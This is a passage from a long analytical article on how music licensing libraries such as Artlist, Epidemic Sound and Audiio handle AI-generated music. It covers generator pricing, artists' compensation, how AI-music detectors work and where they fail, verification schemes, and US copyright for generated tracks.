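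Blenda's founder, Erik Wahlberg, became chief executive of the whole group in October. Epidemic Sound's *Management team* describes his previous work running a mobile video app and a television production company. His job now is to combine the group's music, sound effects and video businesses into one AI-powered platform. Under a video producer, the group may come to treat music as one part of a finished film rather than as its main product. That would make it easier to offer generated tracks where they are good enough, though Wahlberg's background alone doesn't show that he will.

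### Whether Epidemic has released generated music

Epidemic Sound does not appear to have released any AI-generated music by early December 2026. In late August, four months after announcing its plans, it still told customers that it "doesn't deal in AI-generated music". In September the tools listed on its homepage, *Bring your story to life*, were Studio, Assistant (a conversational search tool), Adapt, Labs and its voiceover product, none of which makes a track from scratch.

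The terms for artists are a better guide, because Epidemic Sound introduced new payments with both Voices and Adapt. In mid-November, those were still the only AI features for which it listed artist pay. If it had launched a music generator and kept to its principle that AI music must bring artists revenue, the terms should have included a third payment scheme.

Epidemic has a commercial reason to be careful. Epidemic Sound's *AI is changing how creators work* reports that in the company's 2026 survey of online creators, 93% associated AI with significant risks in music, sound or content creation, and 44% worried about fully generated content appearing without disclosure. Epidemic sells human-made music, so it had an interest in finding such worries, but it also hopes these creators will pay for its generated audio. It could test a generator with a small group of them in Labs, where it adds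 and removes features at any time, without changing what it tells everyone else about the catalogue.

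## Artlist and the case for selling generated music

Artlist, an Israeli company that licenses music, footage and sound effects to video makers, chose the approach that Read rejected. On 26 March 2026, it added a music generator to the AI tools its customers already used to make images, video and voiceovers (Artlist, 2026). Customers describe the music in text or supply up to ten images to suggest a mood, and the generator produces a track between 30 seconds and three minutes long.

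Artlist's customers generate music with one of two Google models, Lyria 3 or the longer-form Lyria 3 Pro. Artlist adds a feature called Artlist Sound, which refines the customer's prompt to give the model clearer musical direction.

At launch, the generator came with Artlist's AI and business plans and with Artlist Max, which combines the AI tools with the catalogue. Customers pay from a monthly allowance of credits, which also covers images, video and voiceovers. A Lyria 3 track costs 150 credits and a Lyria 3 Pro track costs 300, according to Artlist's *Understanding AI credits for Music Generation*. Artlist deducts the credits even if the customer discards the track.

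Artlist does not add music from its generator to its catalogue. It tells customers that human composers and artists created all the music in the catalogue, and that none of it is AI-generated. Audiio, Epidemic Sound and Artlist all describe their catalogues as human-made, but they differ in what else they are willing to sell.

### Forty seconds of music, found or generated

Suppose an editor is making a 40-second film for an animal shelter. For the first 25 seconds a nervous dog sits in a kennel, and then a family arrives to adopt it. The editor wants quiet piano until the family arrives, then something hopeful.

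She can filter the catalogue for instrumental piano tracks and narrow the results by mood and tempo. She can also paste in a link to a song she likes, and Artlist will suggest 20 similar ones. Listening to half a minute of each takes ten minutes. Say she finds a piano piece whose strings enter at 1:10. To line up that moment with second 25 of the film, she uses the track from 0:45 to 1:25. She then fades in the opening and splices the track's final chord onto the end, because the music would otherwise stop mid-phrase. If the track comes with stems, she can also lower the piano under a narrator. A practised editor might finish all this in half an hour, but the search could take much longer if none of the 20 songs fits.

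To generate the music instead, she has to use Lyria 3 Pro, because the cheaper model stops at 30 seconds. Artlist's menu offers lengths from 30 seconds to two and a half minutes in half-minute steps, plus an automatic option. She can't select 40 seconds, but she could choose one minute and ask for strings at second 25 and an ending at second 40.

The model's output may not match those timings. Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5* includes sample prompts that assign instruments to exact stretches of time, such as a piano that enters after ten seconds. But those prompts are for a newer model than the two that Artlist lists. Artlist's own sample prompt describes a soft start that gradually builds to a climax, but gives no timings.

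Each attempt takes up to a minute, and Artlist warns that a polished result may need several. Five attempts would take about five minutes, plus the time to listen and rewrite the prompt. If the best version changes mood at second 28, she can cut three seconds from the opening, as she would have with a catalogue track. She gets no stems, though, so she can't easily lower the piano on its own.

The generator costs more than the catalogue. Artlist charges $14.99 for a single month of its music and sound effects plan and $19.99 for AI Starter, the cheapest plan with the music generator. With annual billing, the prices start at $9.99 and $11.99 a month. AI Starter includes 16,500 credits, which Artlist equates to 110 songs, but that figure is for the 30-second model. If the editor spent all her credits on Lyria 3 Pro, she would get 55 attempts. Her five attempts would use about $1.80 of a monthly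 subscription, or $1.10 of an annual one. The catalogue has no charge per track, and Artlist's *Pro License* (2026) allows up to 40 song downloads a day.

An editor who already pays for AI video gets the music generator without a second subscription, so it may well be the cheaper choice for her. She can also keep using a generated track in new films after she cancels, whereas a catalogue track stays licensed only in the films she published while subscribed.

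### Adobe and Shutterstock

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop and Premiere Pro, has gone further towards fitting music to a film. On 20 August 2026, it put Generate Music, which runs on its own Firefly Music Model, on general release in its AI studio, Firefly. A user can upload a video and receive a suggested prompt, and Adobe says the resulting track suits the video's length and mood. That should spare the shelter's editor from trimming a one-minute track, though the strings may still not come in when the family enters.

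For TechRadar's *I tested Adobe Firefly's 3 new AI audio tools for creators*, Steve Clark uploaded a 27-second clip from a product review and got four tracks within a couple of seconds. Clark found them "a bit generic" but got much better results after adding words such as "jazz" and "cinematic" and raising the energy setting. The test is one reviewer's impression of one clip, and Clark doesn't report whether the music changed when the picture did. It suggests that the first result often needs refining, as Artlist also warns.

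Clark also cites a Berklee College of Music survey of video creators, musicians and marketers, in which 32.7% said they used AI-generated music as the final track in published work. Adobe supported the survey but says it did not control recruitment or the conclusions. If the share is similar among Audiio's customers, many of them already use the kind of music that Read refuses to sell.

Shutterstock, best known for stock photographs, relaunched its library on 11 June as a platform where customers can edit human-made content with AI or generate something new (Shutterstock, 2026). A feature called Model Match sends each prompt to whichever AI model suits the task, and Shutterstock advertises access to "leading generative AI models" rather than one of its own. Shutterstock lists image and video generation among the features, but not music. The relaunch is evidence that stock libraries are adopting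 Artlist's general approach, but it is weak evidence about demand for generated songs.

Using another company's model lets Artlist offer a generator without paying to train one, and it can change suppliers if a better model appears. It has already promised more music models. But it depends on Google, which competes for the same customers by offering Lyria in its own video app. Google released Lyria 3.5 on 29 July (Google, 2026), while Artlist's instructions still list the two older models. Adobe controls when its own model improves and what it is trained on, but has to pay for both.

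### Fit, speed, access and choice

The best argument for a generator is that it can fit the music to the film. With a catalogue track, the editor has to adjust the track to the film or the film to the track, whereas a generator can, in principle, change the mood at the right point in the film. This argument is stronger for Adobe than for Artlist, whose generator accepts text and still images but not video, so it can only get the timing from the editor's description.

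Sellers also promise speed. Esther Rehema, a fashion and lifestyle creator whom Adobe quotes, says a job that once took "hours and hours of searching" can now take seconds, though Adobe had reason to pick an enthusiastic customer. Generating music for the shelter film would save perhaps fifteen minutes if the catalogue has a suitable track. But nearly four in five respondents to the Berklee survey post videos daily or several times a week, and saving fifteen minutes a day adds up to about 90 hours a year.

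In an interview with Artlist's blog, Joshua Davies, the company's chief innovation officer, describes AI as the next step in removing barriers for people who lack money or technical skill. Davies, who founded a company that made cheaper software for film effects, says Artlist first made music licensing easy and then did the same for footage and sound effects.

Ordinary background music was already easy to get, because anyone can use the whole catalogue for a month for $14.99. A generator widens access much more for music that no library could stock. A small bakery that can't afford a songwriter might want a jingle in Portuguese with its name in the chorus, and Artlist's generator accepts custom lyrics in Portuguese. No musician loses a commission if the bakery would never have hired one.

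Artlist's final argument is that offering generated music gives customers more choice. *The best AI music generator for creators* invites them to generate music when they need specific sounds, or to explore a catalogue "created by real artists". Filmmakers who want only human-made music can still get it, while those who don't mind generated music have an extra option. From the buyer's point of view, this argument is hard for Audiio to answer unless the generator makes the catalogue worse, for instance because Artlist spends less on it.

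There is no direct evidence that this has happened. In June, Artlist began proceedings to lay off about 200 of its 500 employees as it moved to an "AI-Native" way of operating, according to Globes' *Israeli AI stock catalog co Artlist lays off 200* (2026). The statement Globes quotes doesn't identify the jobs being cut, so it is unclear whether they include the in-house experts who choose the catalogue's music.

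Artlist's advice on generated music is less enthusiastic than its launch release. The release recommended AI Music for global campaigns and commercial films, but *Royalty-free music and AI music* recommends Artlist's catalogue for those jobs and AI for prototypes, experiments and quick social media posts. It rates the catalogue's quality as "high and reliable" and AI music's as "variable", and concedes that the licensing of AI music "can be less clear". Artlist profits from both products, so it has little reason to exaggerate the generator's faults.

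### The musicians who built the catalogue

According to Davies, Artlist began with music licensing and added the rest later. Its musicians therefore helped attract customers, and Artlist now sells those customers a substitute for the musicians' work. When the shelter's editor generates a piano piece instead of licensing one, a pianist in the catalogue misses out on having their music used. Whether the pianist also loses money depends on their contract, but if enough editors do the same, Artlist will need less new piano music from anyone.

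Other companies pay contributors for some uses of AI. Epidemic Sound has its bonus pool for adapted tracks, and Shutterstock says contributors still earn royalties when customers edit their work with AI and license the result. Artlist's launch release and its guides to the generator mention no payment to catalogue musicians for generated tracks.

A Lyria track has no source recording whose maker Artlist could pay, but musicians' recordings may still have contributed to it through training. Billboard reported in January 2024 that Google had trained earlier music models on copyrighted recordings before approaching the rights holders for licences, as Music Business Worldwide noted in its report on Artlist's launch. Billboard's story came two years before Lyria 3, so it doesn't establish what Lyria 3 was trained on. But Artlist can't easily reassure its musicians about training that another company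 carried out.

Artlist responds to the charge of competition in *Royalty-free music and AI music*, arguing that the best workflows combine catalogue music with AI music. It gives the example of an editor who tries out ideas on a rough cut with AI music, then replaces it with a catalogue track for the final version. Musicians lose little there, since the finished film still uses their work. But Artlist also suggests using the catalogue for a brand's main campaigns and AI for its daily social media clips. A brand that used to take all its music from the catalogue would then take much less, as the objection predicts.

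Davies compares the fear that AI will replace artists to the expectation that digital cameras would make photographers obsolete. He says the most talented storytellers rise to the top with each new tool. The "artists" in his answer are mostly Artlist's customers, and the answer is reasonable for filmmakers, who still choose the story and the mood. But the objection is about the composers who supply Artlist's music. The generator does a composer's part of the job, and the filmmaker who uses it may never have hired her or licensed her music.

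Artlist's licence protects its musicians against one kind of competition. The version that took effect on 4 January 2026, which predates the music generator, forbids customers to use Artlist's AI tools for services that compete with the company or its artists. That rule would presumably bar someone from generating a thousand piano pieces and opening a rival library, but it would not bar the shelter's editor from generating music for her own film.

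### Labels and contributors

Customers are unlikely to confuse the two kinds of music on Artlist's site, because catalogue songs are in the stock section and a generated track appears only in the private history of the customer who made it. People watching a finished film can't see where its music came from. The January licence requires customers to "always clearly disclose" AI output and never mislead others into believing that a human created it. It lists voiceovers, footage and still images as examples, but its definition seems broad enough to cover music. Read literally, it would require the shelter to tell viewers that AI made the soundtrack. The licence does not specify where the notice should go.

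In 2023, Google DeepMind extended SynthID, a watermark that software can detect but people are not meant to notice, to AI-generated music. RouteNote's *Google upgrades AI music creation with Lyria 3.5* notes that Google mentioned SynthID when announcing Lyria 3 but not when announcing Lyria 3.5. Tracks from Artlist's generator therefore probably contain the watermark, though Artlist's guides don't mention it.

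Artlist currently accepts sound effects, footage and video templates from outside contributors, but it has closed music submissions without giving a reason. If it reopened them, its ban on generated music in the catalogue would still apply. Artlist says its in-house experts review every song, but it doesn't explain how they would recognise a generated one.

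## Whether "human-made" can be defined and checked

Someone has to decide what counts as generated music before Artlist's reviewers or Audiio's unnamed detector can keep it out of a catalogue. A lot of music now falls between a string quartet playing in a church, which is clearly human-made, and a song generated from one line of text, which clearly isn't. The platforms that have written rules for this music disagree.

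### Five tracks under three sets of rules

Suppose a library receives these tracks:

- a folk song whose singer used AI only for mastering, the final adjustment of loudness and tone
- a soul song built around a vocal that the producer extracted from an old demo tape with AI
- a rock song that a band wrote and played, except for one drum part from a generator
- a ballad that a songwriter recorded with a guitar and then gave to a generator, which returned a full band and a new singer
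- a piano piece that someone made with a single prompt

Steam Music refuses tracks that are "entirely AI-generated without human involvement" but accepts AI as a tool that supports a musician. Bandcamp bans music and audio generated "wholly or in substantial part by AI", according to the policy text in 5 Mag, a house music magazine. SubmitHub relies instead on its detector's 85% cut-off, which applies even if someone altered the track after generating it.

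| Track | Steam Music | Bandcamp | SubmitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mastering | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts if it scores under 85% |
| AI-separated vocal | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts if it scores under 85% |
| One generated drum part | Accepts, but asks the artist to disclose it | Depends on what "substantial" means | Accepts if it scores under 85% |
| Demo rearranged by a generator | Unclear | Refuses | Probably refuses |
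| One prompt | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if the detector catches it |

Audiio would presumably accept the folk song and the soul song, since it sells a stem separator itself. Its letter plainly excludes the piano piece but doesn't make clear whether the rock song and the ballad are allowed.

Bandcamp prohibits music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, so whether it would allow the rock song depends on how much the drum part matters. Drums may be a small part of a folk-rock arrangement but can be most of what people notice in a dance track. Epidemic Sound's Adapt raises the same question when it adds drums to a piano piece. Bandcamp also asks listeners to report music made "entirely or with heavy reliance" on generative AI, as MusicRadar notes. That wording describes how the musician worked, whereas "in substantial part" describes the finished track. A staff member's impression may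 decide whether a track stays up, because Bandcamp may remove music on suspicion alone, according to Engadget's *Bandcamp prohibits music made ‘wholly or in substantial part’ by AI*.

Steam Music's statement is unclear about the ballad. The track isn't "entirely" generated, because a songwriter was involved. But the statement ends with a promise not to knowingly represent "AI-generated tracks", and a generator produced every sound in this recording. SubmitHub is much clearer that writing the lyrics or the composition yourself earns no exemption.

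People sometimes perform AI-generated songs. "Through My Soul", an AI-generated single credited to an invented singer, Enlly Blue, has more than 11 million views on YouTube. The composer Adrian Younge had his ensemble and the vocalist Loren Oden record it live, according to ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026). Steam Music could accept that version, but a strict reading of Bandcamp's rule might exclude it because the rule covers "music" as well as "audio".

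Audiio could choose any of these rules and still call its catalogue human-made. A ban on generated audio in the finished recording would be the easiest to check. It would exclude the ballad and the rock song but allow Younge's cover, which some customers would find strange. A rule about who composed the song comes closer to what Read's letter praises, but a recording contains very little evidence of who composed it.

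### How many musicians use AI

A library with a strict rule would have to turn away some musicians who don't think of their work as AI music. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) collects several surveys of AI use, and the results depend heavily on who took part. LANDR, which sells automated mastering, surveyed 1,241 people from its own community in late 2025 and found that 87% had used AI somewhere in their production process. Moises, an app best known for separating stems, surveyed 1,525 musicians, about 80% of whom it recruited itself. It found that 67% had used AI in the past year, including 78% of professionals and 60% of hobbyists.

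Collecting societies represent a much broader group of songwriters and composers, and they report lower figures. APRA AMCOS, the society for Australia and New Zealand, found that 38% of 4,274 respondents had used AI in their work in 2024. Spain's SGAE found that 34% of 1,257 respondents had used it and another 17% intended to, while Finland's Teosto found that 47% of 1,108 had. These samples probably resemble Audiio's musicians more closely than LANDR's does. But the APRA AMCOS figure is about two years old, and musicians with strong opinions on AI may have been more likely to answer.

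At least 13% of the sample came through Moises yet reported no AI use, since 80% came through Moises and only 67% of all respondents reported using AI. Some may not have opened the app that year. Others may have used it to isolate a vocal and not thought of that as AI, which would be a problem for any library that relies on musicians to report their own AI use.

These surveys count musicians who use AI, not tracks made with it. A musician who removed the hum from one recording counts the same as one who generates an album every week. If Audiio's 1,000 musicians resembled the APRA AMCOS respondents, about 380 of them would have used AI for something, but most of their songs might still meet Bandcamp's rules. A library has to examine the audio to learn anything about a particular track.

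### How a detector recognises generated audio

The decoder at the end of most generators turns codes into sound in steps, each of which multiplies the number of values. In a common kind of step, called a transposed convolution, the network adds short, overlapping learned patterns to its output at regular intervals. The overlaps are slightly uneven, which leaves a faint ripple that repeats at the same interval. People usually can't hear the ripple, but it produces narrow peaks in the spectrum, which measures how much energy the sound has at each frequency.

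The positions of the peaks follow from the decoder's design. According to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), a single step that multiplies the number of values by *k* leaves *k*/2 + 1 peaks, with *k*/2 rounded down. Their spacing in hertz equals the number of input values per second. A step that turns 6,000 values per second into 48,000 has *k* = 8, so it leaves five peaks, at 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 kilohertz. Several steps in a row leave a denser pattern. In earlier experiments, researchers at the streaming service Deezer trained the same decoder design on different music collections, and the peaks stayed in the same places.

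Deezer's researchers built a simple detector from this. It averages the spectrum over the track, because the melody keeps changing and the ripple doesn't. It then subtracts the smooth part of the spectrum, which leaves the narrow peaks, and keeps the range from 5 to 16 kilohertz. A classifier multiplies the height of the spectrum at each frequency by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the track is generated. To set the weights, an algorithm adjusts them on thousands of correctly labeled tracks until generated tracks score high and human ones score low. The method was over 99% accurate in the researchers' tests.

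Researchers can train a detector of AI-generated music without using a music generator. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) used real recordings and artificial reconstructions of real audio, and reached 99.8% accuracy. If the two sets contain the same songs, the classifier can't tell them apart by musical style, for example by associating slow piano with generated music, and has to use the traces that reconstruction leaves in the sound.

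A detector of this kind therefore identifies audio that has been through a decoder, which isn't quite the same as music that no person made. Younge's live cover should pass, because no decoder produced its sound, but a human performance can fail if it has been through a decoder. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, ran 150 human songs through a neural compressor like the ones generators use. Their detector marked all 150 processed versions as generated and none of the originals. If a singer sang every word of her own demo and then used AI to convert it into another voice, the recording might fail in the same way.

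### New generators and altered recordings

A new generator's decoder may leave peaks in different places, where an older detector gives them no weight. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) trained nine detectors on music from nine of ten generators at a time, then tested them on the one left out. Deezer's published method missed 1.7% of Suno's tracks in this test, 61.3% of Udio's and 97.3% of those from Lyria RealTime, a relative of the Google models that Artlist offers. Even with Lyria RealTime included in training, the method missed 15.6% of that generator's tracks.

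Larger neural networks did far better. They learn from spectrograms, images of how a sound's frequencies change over time, without being told which traces to use. One network, ResNet18+Spec, missed less than 1% of the tracks from each unfamiliar generator, and another, AST, missed at most 7.4%. The Suno tracks came from an older dataset, so the results don't cover Suno's v6 models.

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) says the company can add almost any similar generator to its detector once it has examples. Collecting examples takes time, and until then tracks from the new generator may get through. A library that scans each song only when it arrives would keep those tracks indefinitely, so it needs to rescan its catalogue whenever its detector improves. Read's letter doesn't mention rescanning.

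Small changes to a recording can also defeat a detector. If someone speeds up a generated track by 10%, a peak at 6 kilohertz moves to 6.6. When Liu and colleagues shifted the pitch of generated tracks by one or two semitones and changed their speed by 10%, Deezer's published method missed 93.6% of them and AST missed 4.2%. A person can make this change with free software and may not intend to cheat, since people often speed up music to fit a short video. Ordinary MP3 compression raised the share that AST missed to 24.9% and the share that the commercial detector Ircam Amplify missed to 63.6%.

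Dugelay and colleagues built a detector that can handle changes in a track's speed. Speeding up a track stretches the pattern of peaks in its spectrum on an ordinary frequency scale, but on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, it shifts the whole pattern sideways without changing its shape. The detector slides a learned pattern along the spectrum and takes the best match, whose position also shows how much the speed changed. Its accuracy stayed near-perfect on tracks played at 0.7 to 1.4 times their original speed. It can only match patterns it has learned, so a generator with an unfamiliar decoder could get past it.

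### False positives

When a detector misses a generated track, the library is embarrassed, but when it marks a human-made track as generated (a false positive), the musician loses a sale and possibly their reputation. Most detectors in *MUSEBENCH* produced almost no false positives on human music from the collections they had trained on. Liu and colleagues then tested them on 8,672 tracks that musicians had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, when modern generators did not exist. The table compares each detector's false positives with the generated tracks it missed, and its last column covers human tracks that a generator had remixed.

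| Detector | False positives, familiar collections | False positives, pre-2010 archive | Generated tracks missed | Generated remixes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's published method | 2.0% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 36.8% |
| AST | 0.0% | 20.2% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.0% | Over 40% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ircam Amplify | 9.0% | Not tested | 28.9% | 39.6% |

ResNet18+Spec appears to be the best detector on familiar collections, but it labels more than 40% of unfamiliar human music as AI-generated. The networks may have learned differences between the collections, such as recording quality or file format, along with the traces of generation, which would explain perfect scores on the familiar collections and poor ones elsewhere. Deezer's method does better on the old archive, but Liu and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it tends to label everything as human-made. Its failures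 on unfamiliar generators fit that explanation.

Companies report much better figures for their own detectors. Deezer claims 99.8% accuracy and fewer than one false positive per 10,000 human-made tracks, and SubmitHub says a third party measured its detector at 99.4%. Liu and colleagues trained their own version of Deezer's published method, so the 5.6% figure doesn't measure the tool Deezer sells. Deezer also labels albums instead of single tracks to reduce errors. But a company's accuracy figure means little unless the company describes the music it tested, because the same detector can be perfect on one collection and useless on another.

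Audiio could easily measure its detector's false positive rate by testing it on songs that were in its catalogue in early 2020, before anyone could generate a convincing song from a prompt. Any songs it flagged would almost certainly be false positives. Audiio hasn't published such a figure.

### Tracks that are only partly generated

The remixes in the last column of the table are similar to the songwriter's ballad. Thirty-one professional musicians suggested changes to human recordings, such as richer harmony, and Liu and colleagues used a generator to make those changes to a large set of similar tracks. Deezer's method and Ircam Amplify each classified more than a third of the results as human. A library that banned generated rearrangements could therefore still accept many of them if it used either tool.

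Rigaud and colleagues at Deezer imitated songs with only generated vocals or only generated backing by running that part through the neural compressor. With both parts at normal volume, the detector marked the whole track as generated 98.67% of the time when the backing was artificial, but only 55.33% of the time when the vocals were. When the artificial vocals were 12 decibels quieter, it caught 12% of the tracks. The researchers say artificial vocals are harder to detect because drums and other percussion are strong at the high frequencies where the detector works, and because singers pause.

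The rock band with one generated drum part could therefore fail the test, though Rigaud and colleagues tested whole backing tracks, not drums alone. A song with a generated singer would have a fair chance of passing. Most customers would surely think a fake singer a worse breach of "human-made" than a fake drummer, so the detector is more likely to miss the worse breach.

Rigaud and colleagues tried separating tracks into stems and testing each one. When the backing was artificial and the singer was real, the detector marked the separated vocals as generated 94.7% of the time, because separation had spread traces of the artificial backing into the vocals. A method that accounts for how loud each part is at each moment reduced this to 26.2%. The researchers recommend that anyone who uses such a system let musicians appeal, especially where money is at stake.

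A client who receives a finished film is even less able to check the music. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (2026) found that detectors designed for streaming performed much worse on broadcast audio, where people often talk over the music. The library therefore has to check the track before it is mixed with other sound.

### What the error rates do to a catalogue

The effect of a detector's errors depends on how much generated music arrives. Suppose a library receives 10,000 submissions and accepts every track that its detector passes. The detector catches 95% of generated tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

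If 5% of 10,000 submissions are generated, the detector catches 475 of the 500 generated tracks and misses 25. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human-made tracks, so one in six of the 570 flagged tracks is human-made. Only 0.27% of the accepted tracks are generated.

If 40% are generated, the same detector catches 3,800 and misses 200. It flags only 60 human tracks, so fewer than 2% of its flags are wrong. But the library accepts 6,140 tracks, and 200 of them, about 3.3%, are generated. At Audiio's stated rate of 50 to 100 new songs a week, that would be between 85 and 170 generated songs a year.

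The false positive rate matters most when generated music is scarce. If 5% of 10,000 submissions are generated and the false positive rate is 5.6%, as Liu and colleagues measured on old recordings, rather than 1%, the detector would catch 475 generated tracks but wrongly flag 532 human-made ones. More than half of the flagged tracks would be human-made.

Which case is more realistic depends on which tracks one counts. Deezer counts only fully generated tracks. They made up about 10% of daily uploads in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), and 28% that September, according to Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025). In June 2026 they made up more than half of uploads on peak days, and about 90,000 arrived every day.

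SubmitHub ran its detector, SH Labs, on more than a million songs released in July 2026. It classed 23.2% as fully generated and another 15.3% as containing generated audio that people had modified, according to Simpson, in *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI*. Simpson's headline combines the two figures, for a total of 38.5%, as does Kielty's (2026), *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*. Kielty's headline is wrong if "AI-generated" means the whole track. Simpson's "used AI" is also imprecise, because the total leaves out musicians who used AI in ways that leave no trace in the audio, such as asking a chatbot for a chord progression. The share of new music that used AI in some way is therefore probably higher than 38.5%.

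A licensing library may receive less generated music than a streaming service. Deezer believes most people who upload generated music want to collect royalties from fake listeners, and found that up to 85% of the streams of fully generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. That scheme doesn't work on a library whose customers are filmmakers. SubmitHub's uploads may be a better guide, because people send music there for a human curator to hear. About 11% of one month's tracks scored 85% or higher. If 11% of its submissions were generated, the imaginary library would accept 55 generated tracks, or 0.6% of its new music, and about 8% of its flags would be wrong.

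Staff who choose songs by ear would reject some of these tracks anyway, but not all of them. Curators on SubmitHub approved 16% of the high-scoring tracks they received, compared with 31% of the others.

### Declarations, project files and certificates

Because no detector alone can determine whether a track is human-made, a library also needs evidence from the musician. The easiest to collect is a signed declaration. Steam Music asks artists to disclose anything in their submissions that AI generated or significantly influenced, and a false answer could give a library grounds to drop the track.

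SubmitHub's experience suggests that many answers are wrong. Of the artists whose music it flagged this year, 31% said they had used no AI tools. SubmitHub believes they are hiding their use, while Simpson points out that the detector may have wrongly flagged some of them. If the claimed 99.4% accuracy holds for SubmitHub's uploads, at most 0.6% of all tracks are errors. That is about a twentieth of the 11% with high scores, so false positives could explain only a small part of the denials. But the detector might be less accurate on unfamiliar music, as *MUSEBENCH* showed with other detectors. Some artists may also have answered honestly by their own definition, like the Moises respondents who perhaps didn't count separating a vocal.

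A declaration is even weaker if it comes from a company between the musician and the library. For *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) published their own AI-generated songs through 11 independent distributors, the firms that deliver recordings to streaming services, and found the distributors' AI policies inconsistent and largely unenforced. A song's presence on Spotify is therefore no evidence that a person made it. A library that recruits from labels, as Audiio does, should ask what the label checked.

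Project files are much better evidence. Recording software saves a session in which each instrument has its own track, often with rejected takes, edits and notes that the musician moved around. A musician whose song the detector wrongly flagged could clear her name in minutes by sharing the session. The files can also reveal generated vocals that the detector missed. They aren't proof, because generators now offer separate layers that a user could arrange in a session, but faking rejected takes of a guitar solo is hard. Some musicians will have lost the files for older songs, and others won't want to reveal their working methods.

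Opening 10,000 session files would take too long, so a library would probably request them only for flagged tracks. In the illustration with 5% generated music, staff would examine 570 sessions and could clear most of the 95 human-made tracks flagged by mistake. They would still miss the 25 generated tracks that were not flagged.

Certification moves the check to another company. The advertising agency TBWA\Chiat\Day LA built Played by Humans, which scans songs for traces of AI audio and gives those that pass a stamp anyone can verify. It has examined more than 1.6 million tracks, according to ArtistDirect's article on Younge's cover. A filmmaker could show the stamp to a client without relying on the library's word. But it depends on the same kind of audio analysis as a detector, and the number of scans doesn't show how accurate they were. The name is also narrower than Audiio's "Human Made",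 since Younge's version of "Through My Soul" was played by humans whether a person or AI composed it.

RTM Audio sells signed certificates and calls a track AI only if two independent systems both flag it, according to AI Musicpreneur. By the company's own figures, its false positive rate is 0.06% on 8,236 finished recordings, or about five tracks. Requiring two flags protects musicians but lets more generated music in. Suppose the imaginary library bought a second detector as good as the first, and the two made their mistakes independently. With 40% of submissions generated, wrongful flags would fall from 60 to about one, but missed generated tracks would rise from 200 to 390. Two detectors that both look for decoder traces would probably share many mistakes, which would shrink both effects.

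Some platforms check the artist instead of the song. Spotify introduced a "Verified by Spotify" badge in April 2026. SubmitHub reports that the badge requires at least 10,000 monthly listeners for three months, although some artists with far fewer have it. Audiio could check artists more easily, since it deals with its musicians directly and describes them as touring artists. That would exclude invented singers like Enlly Blue, but it wouldn't stop a real musician from submitting AI-generated tracks.

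An outside auditor could test the whole process by picking 200 songs at random from the catalogue and asking for the project files of each, whether or not the detector had flagged it. If 3.3% of the catalogue were generated, the sample would contain six or seven such songs on average, with about a one in a thousand chance of containing none. If only 0.27% were generated, the sample would contain none almost 60% of the time, and the auditor would need about 1,100 songs for a 95% chance of including at least one. A small audit could therefore show that Audiio's catalogue is mostly human-made, but it couldn't confirm that "all" of it is.

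## Whether human-made music is legally safer to license

Even if an auditor confirmed that people made every track in Audiio's catalogue, that wouldn't be enough to make the music "original and safe", as Read promises it is, because a filmmaker has other legal worries. She may want to stop a rival from using the same tune. She also doesn't want to be accused of copying a song, and if she is, she wants the company that sold her the music to pay.

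### Who owns a generated tune

US copyright protects only works with a human author. The US Copyright Office applied this rule to AI in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The Office concluded that writing a prompt doesn't by itself make someone the author of what a current generator produces. A prompt such as "slow solo piano, melancholy" conveys an idea, and copyright doesn't protect ideas. The software determines the notes, rhythm and sound, and they change if the user runs the prompt again. In the Office's view, rewriting the prompt many times doesn't make the user the author, because the user is still choosing among results whose details the software determined.

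People who contribute more can own the copyright in their own work if it remains perceptible in the output, in their creative changes to generated material, and in their creative arrangements of it. A folk singer who uses AI only for mastering owns her recording. A band with one generated drum part owns everything except that part. A songwriter who gives a guitar demo to a generator still owns the melody and words she wrote, as far as they remain in the output, but not the generated vocals and backing, which have no human author. Nobody owns the copyright in a piano piece generated from a single prompt.

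The courts have decided only the easy case, in which a machine is named as the sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had tried to register the copyright in a picture that way, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later. The ruling doesn't establish how much human work copyright requires. Another applicant, Jason Allen, raised that question by suing in Colorado over an image he had refined with more than 600 prompts.

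Suno, which sells an AI music generator, assigns its rights in a song to paying subscribers but gives no warranty "that any copyright will vest in any Output", according to Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don't Grant Copyright* (2026), a guest article by Hunter Hillman of the company Daydream. Artlist, which also sells AI generators, assigns customers whatever rights it has in their AI output, "if any".

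Hillman goes further and argues that Suno remains the author of every composition it generates, so it could one day claim royalties from songs that contain its output. Suno did stop telling subscribers that they "owned" their songs after it settled a lawsuit with Warner Music, but changing its terms doesn't make it the author. If no person controlled the notes, neither Suno nor the subscriber has copyright in them, though Suno could still hold subscribers to their contract.

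Suppose a bakery uses AI to generate the music for a jingle, and its owner writes the words. The jingle becomes popular, and a rival bakery puts different words to the same melody. The owner's copyright covers only her lyrics, which the rival didn't take. She might eventually get trademark protection if customers came to recognise the tune as hers, but that would be slower and less certain. If she had paid a composer and obtained the copyright in writing, she could have told the rival to stop. The rival may not need to copy the melody at all, because Artlist warns that its tools may generate similar or identical output for other users.

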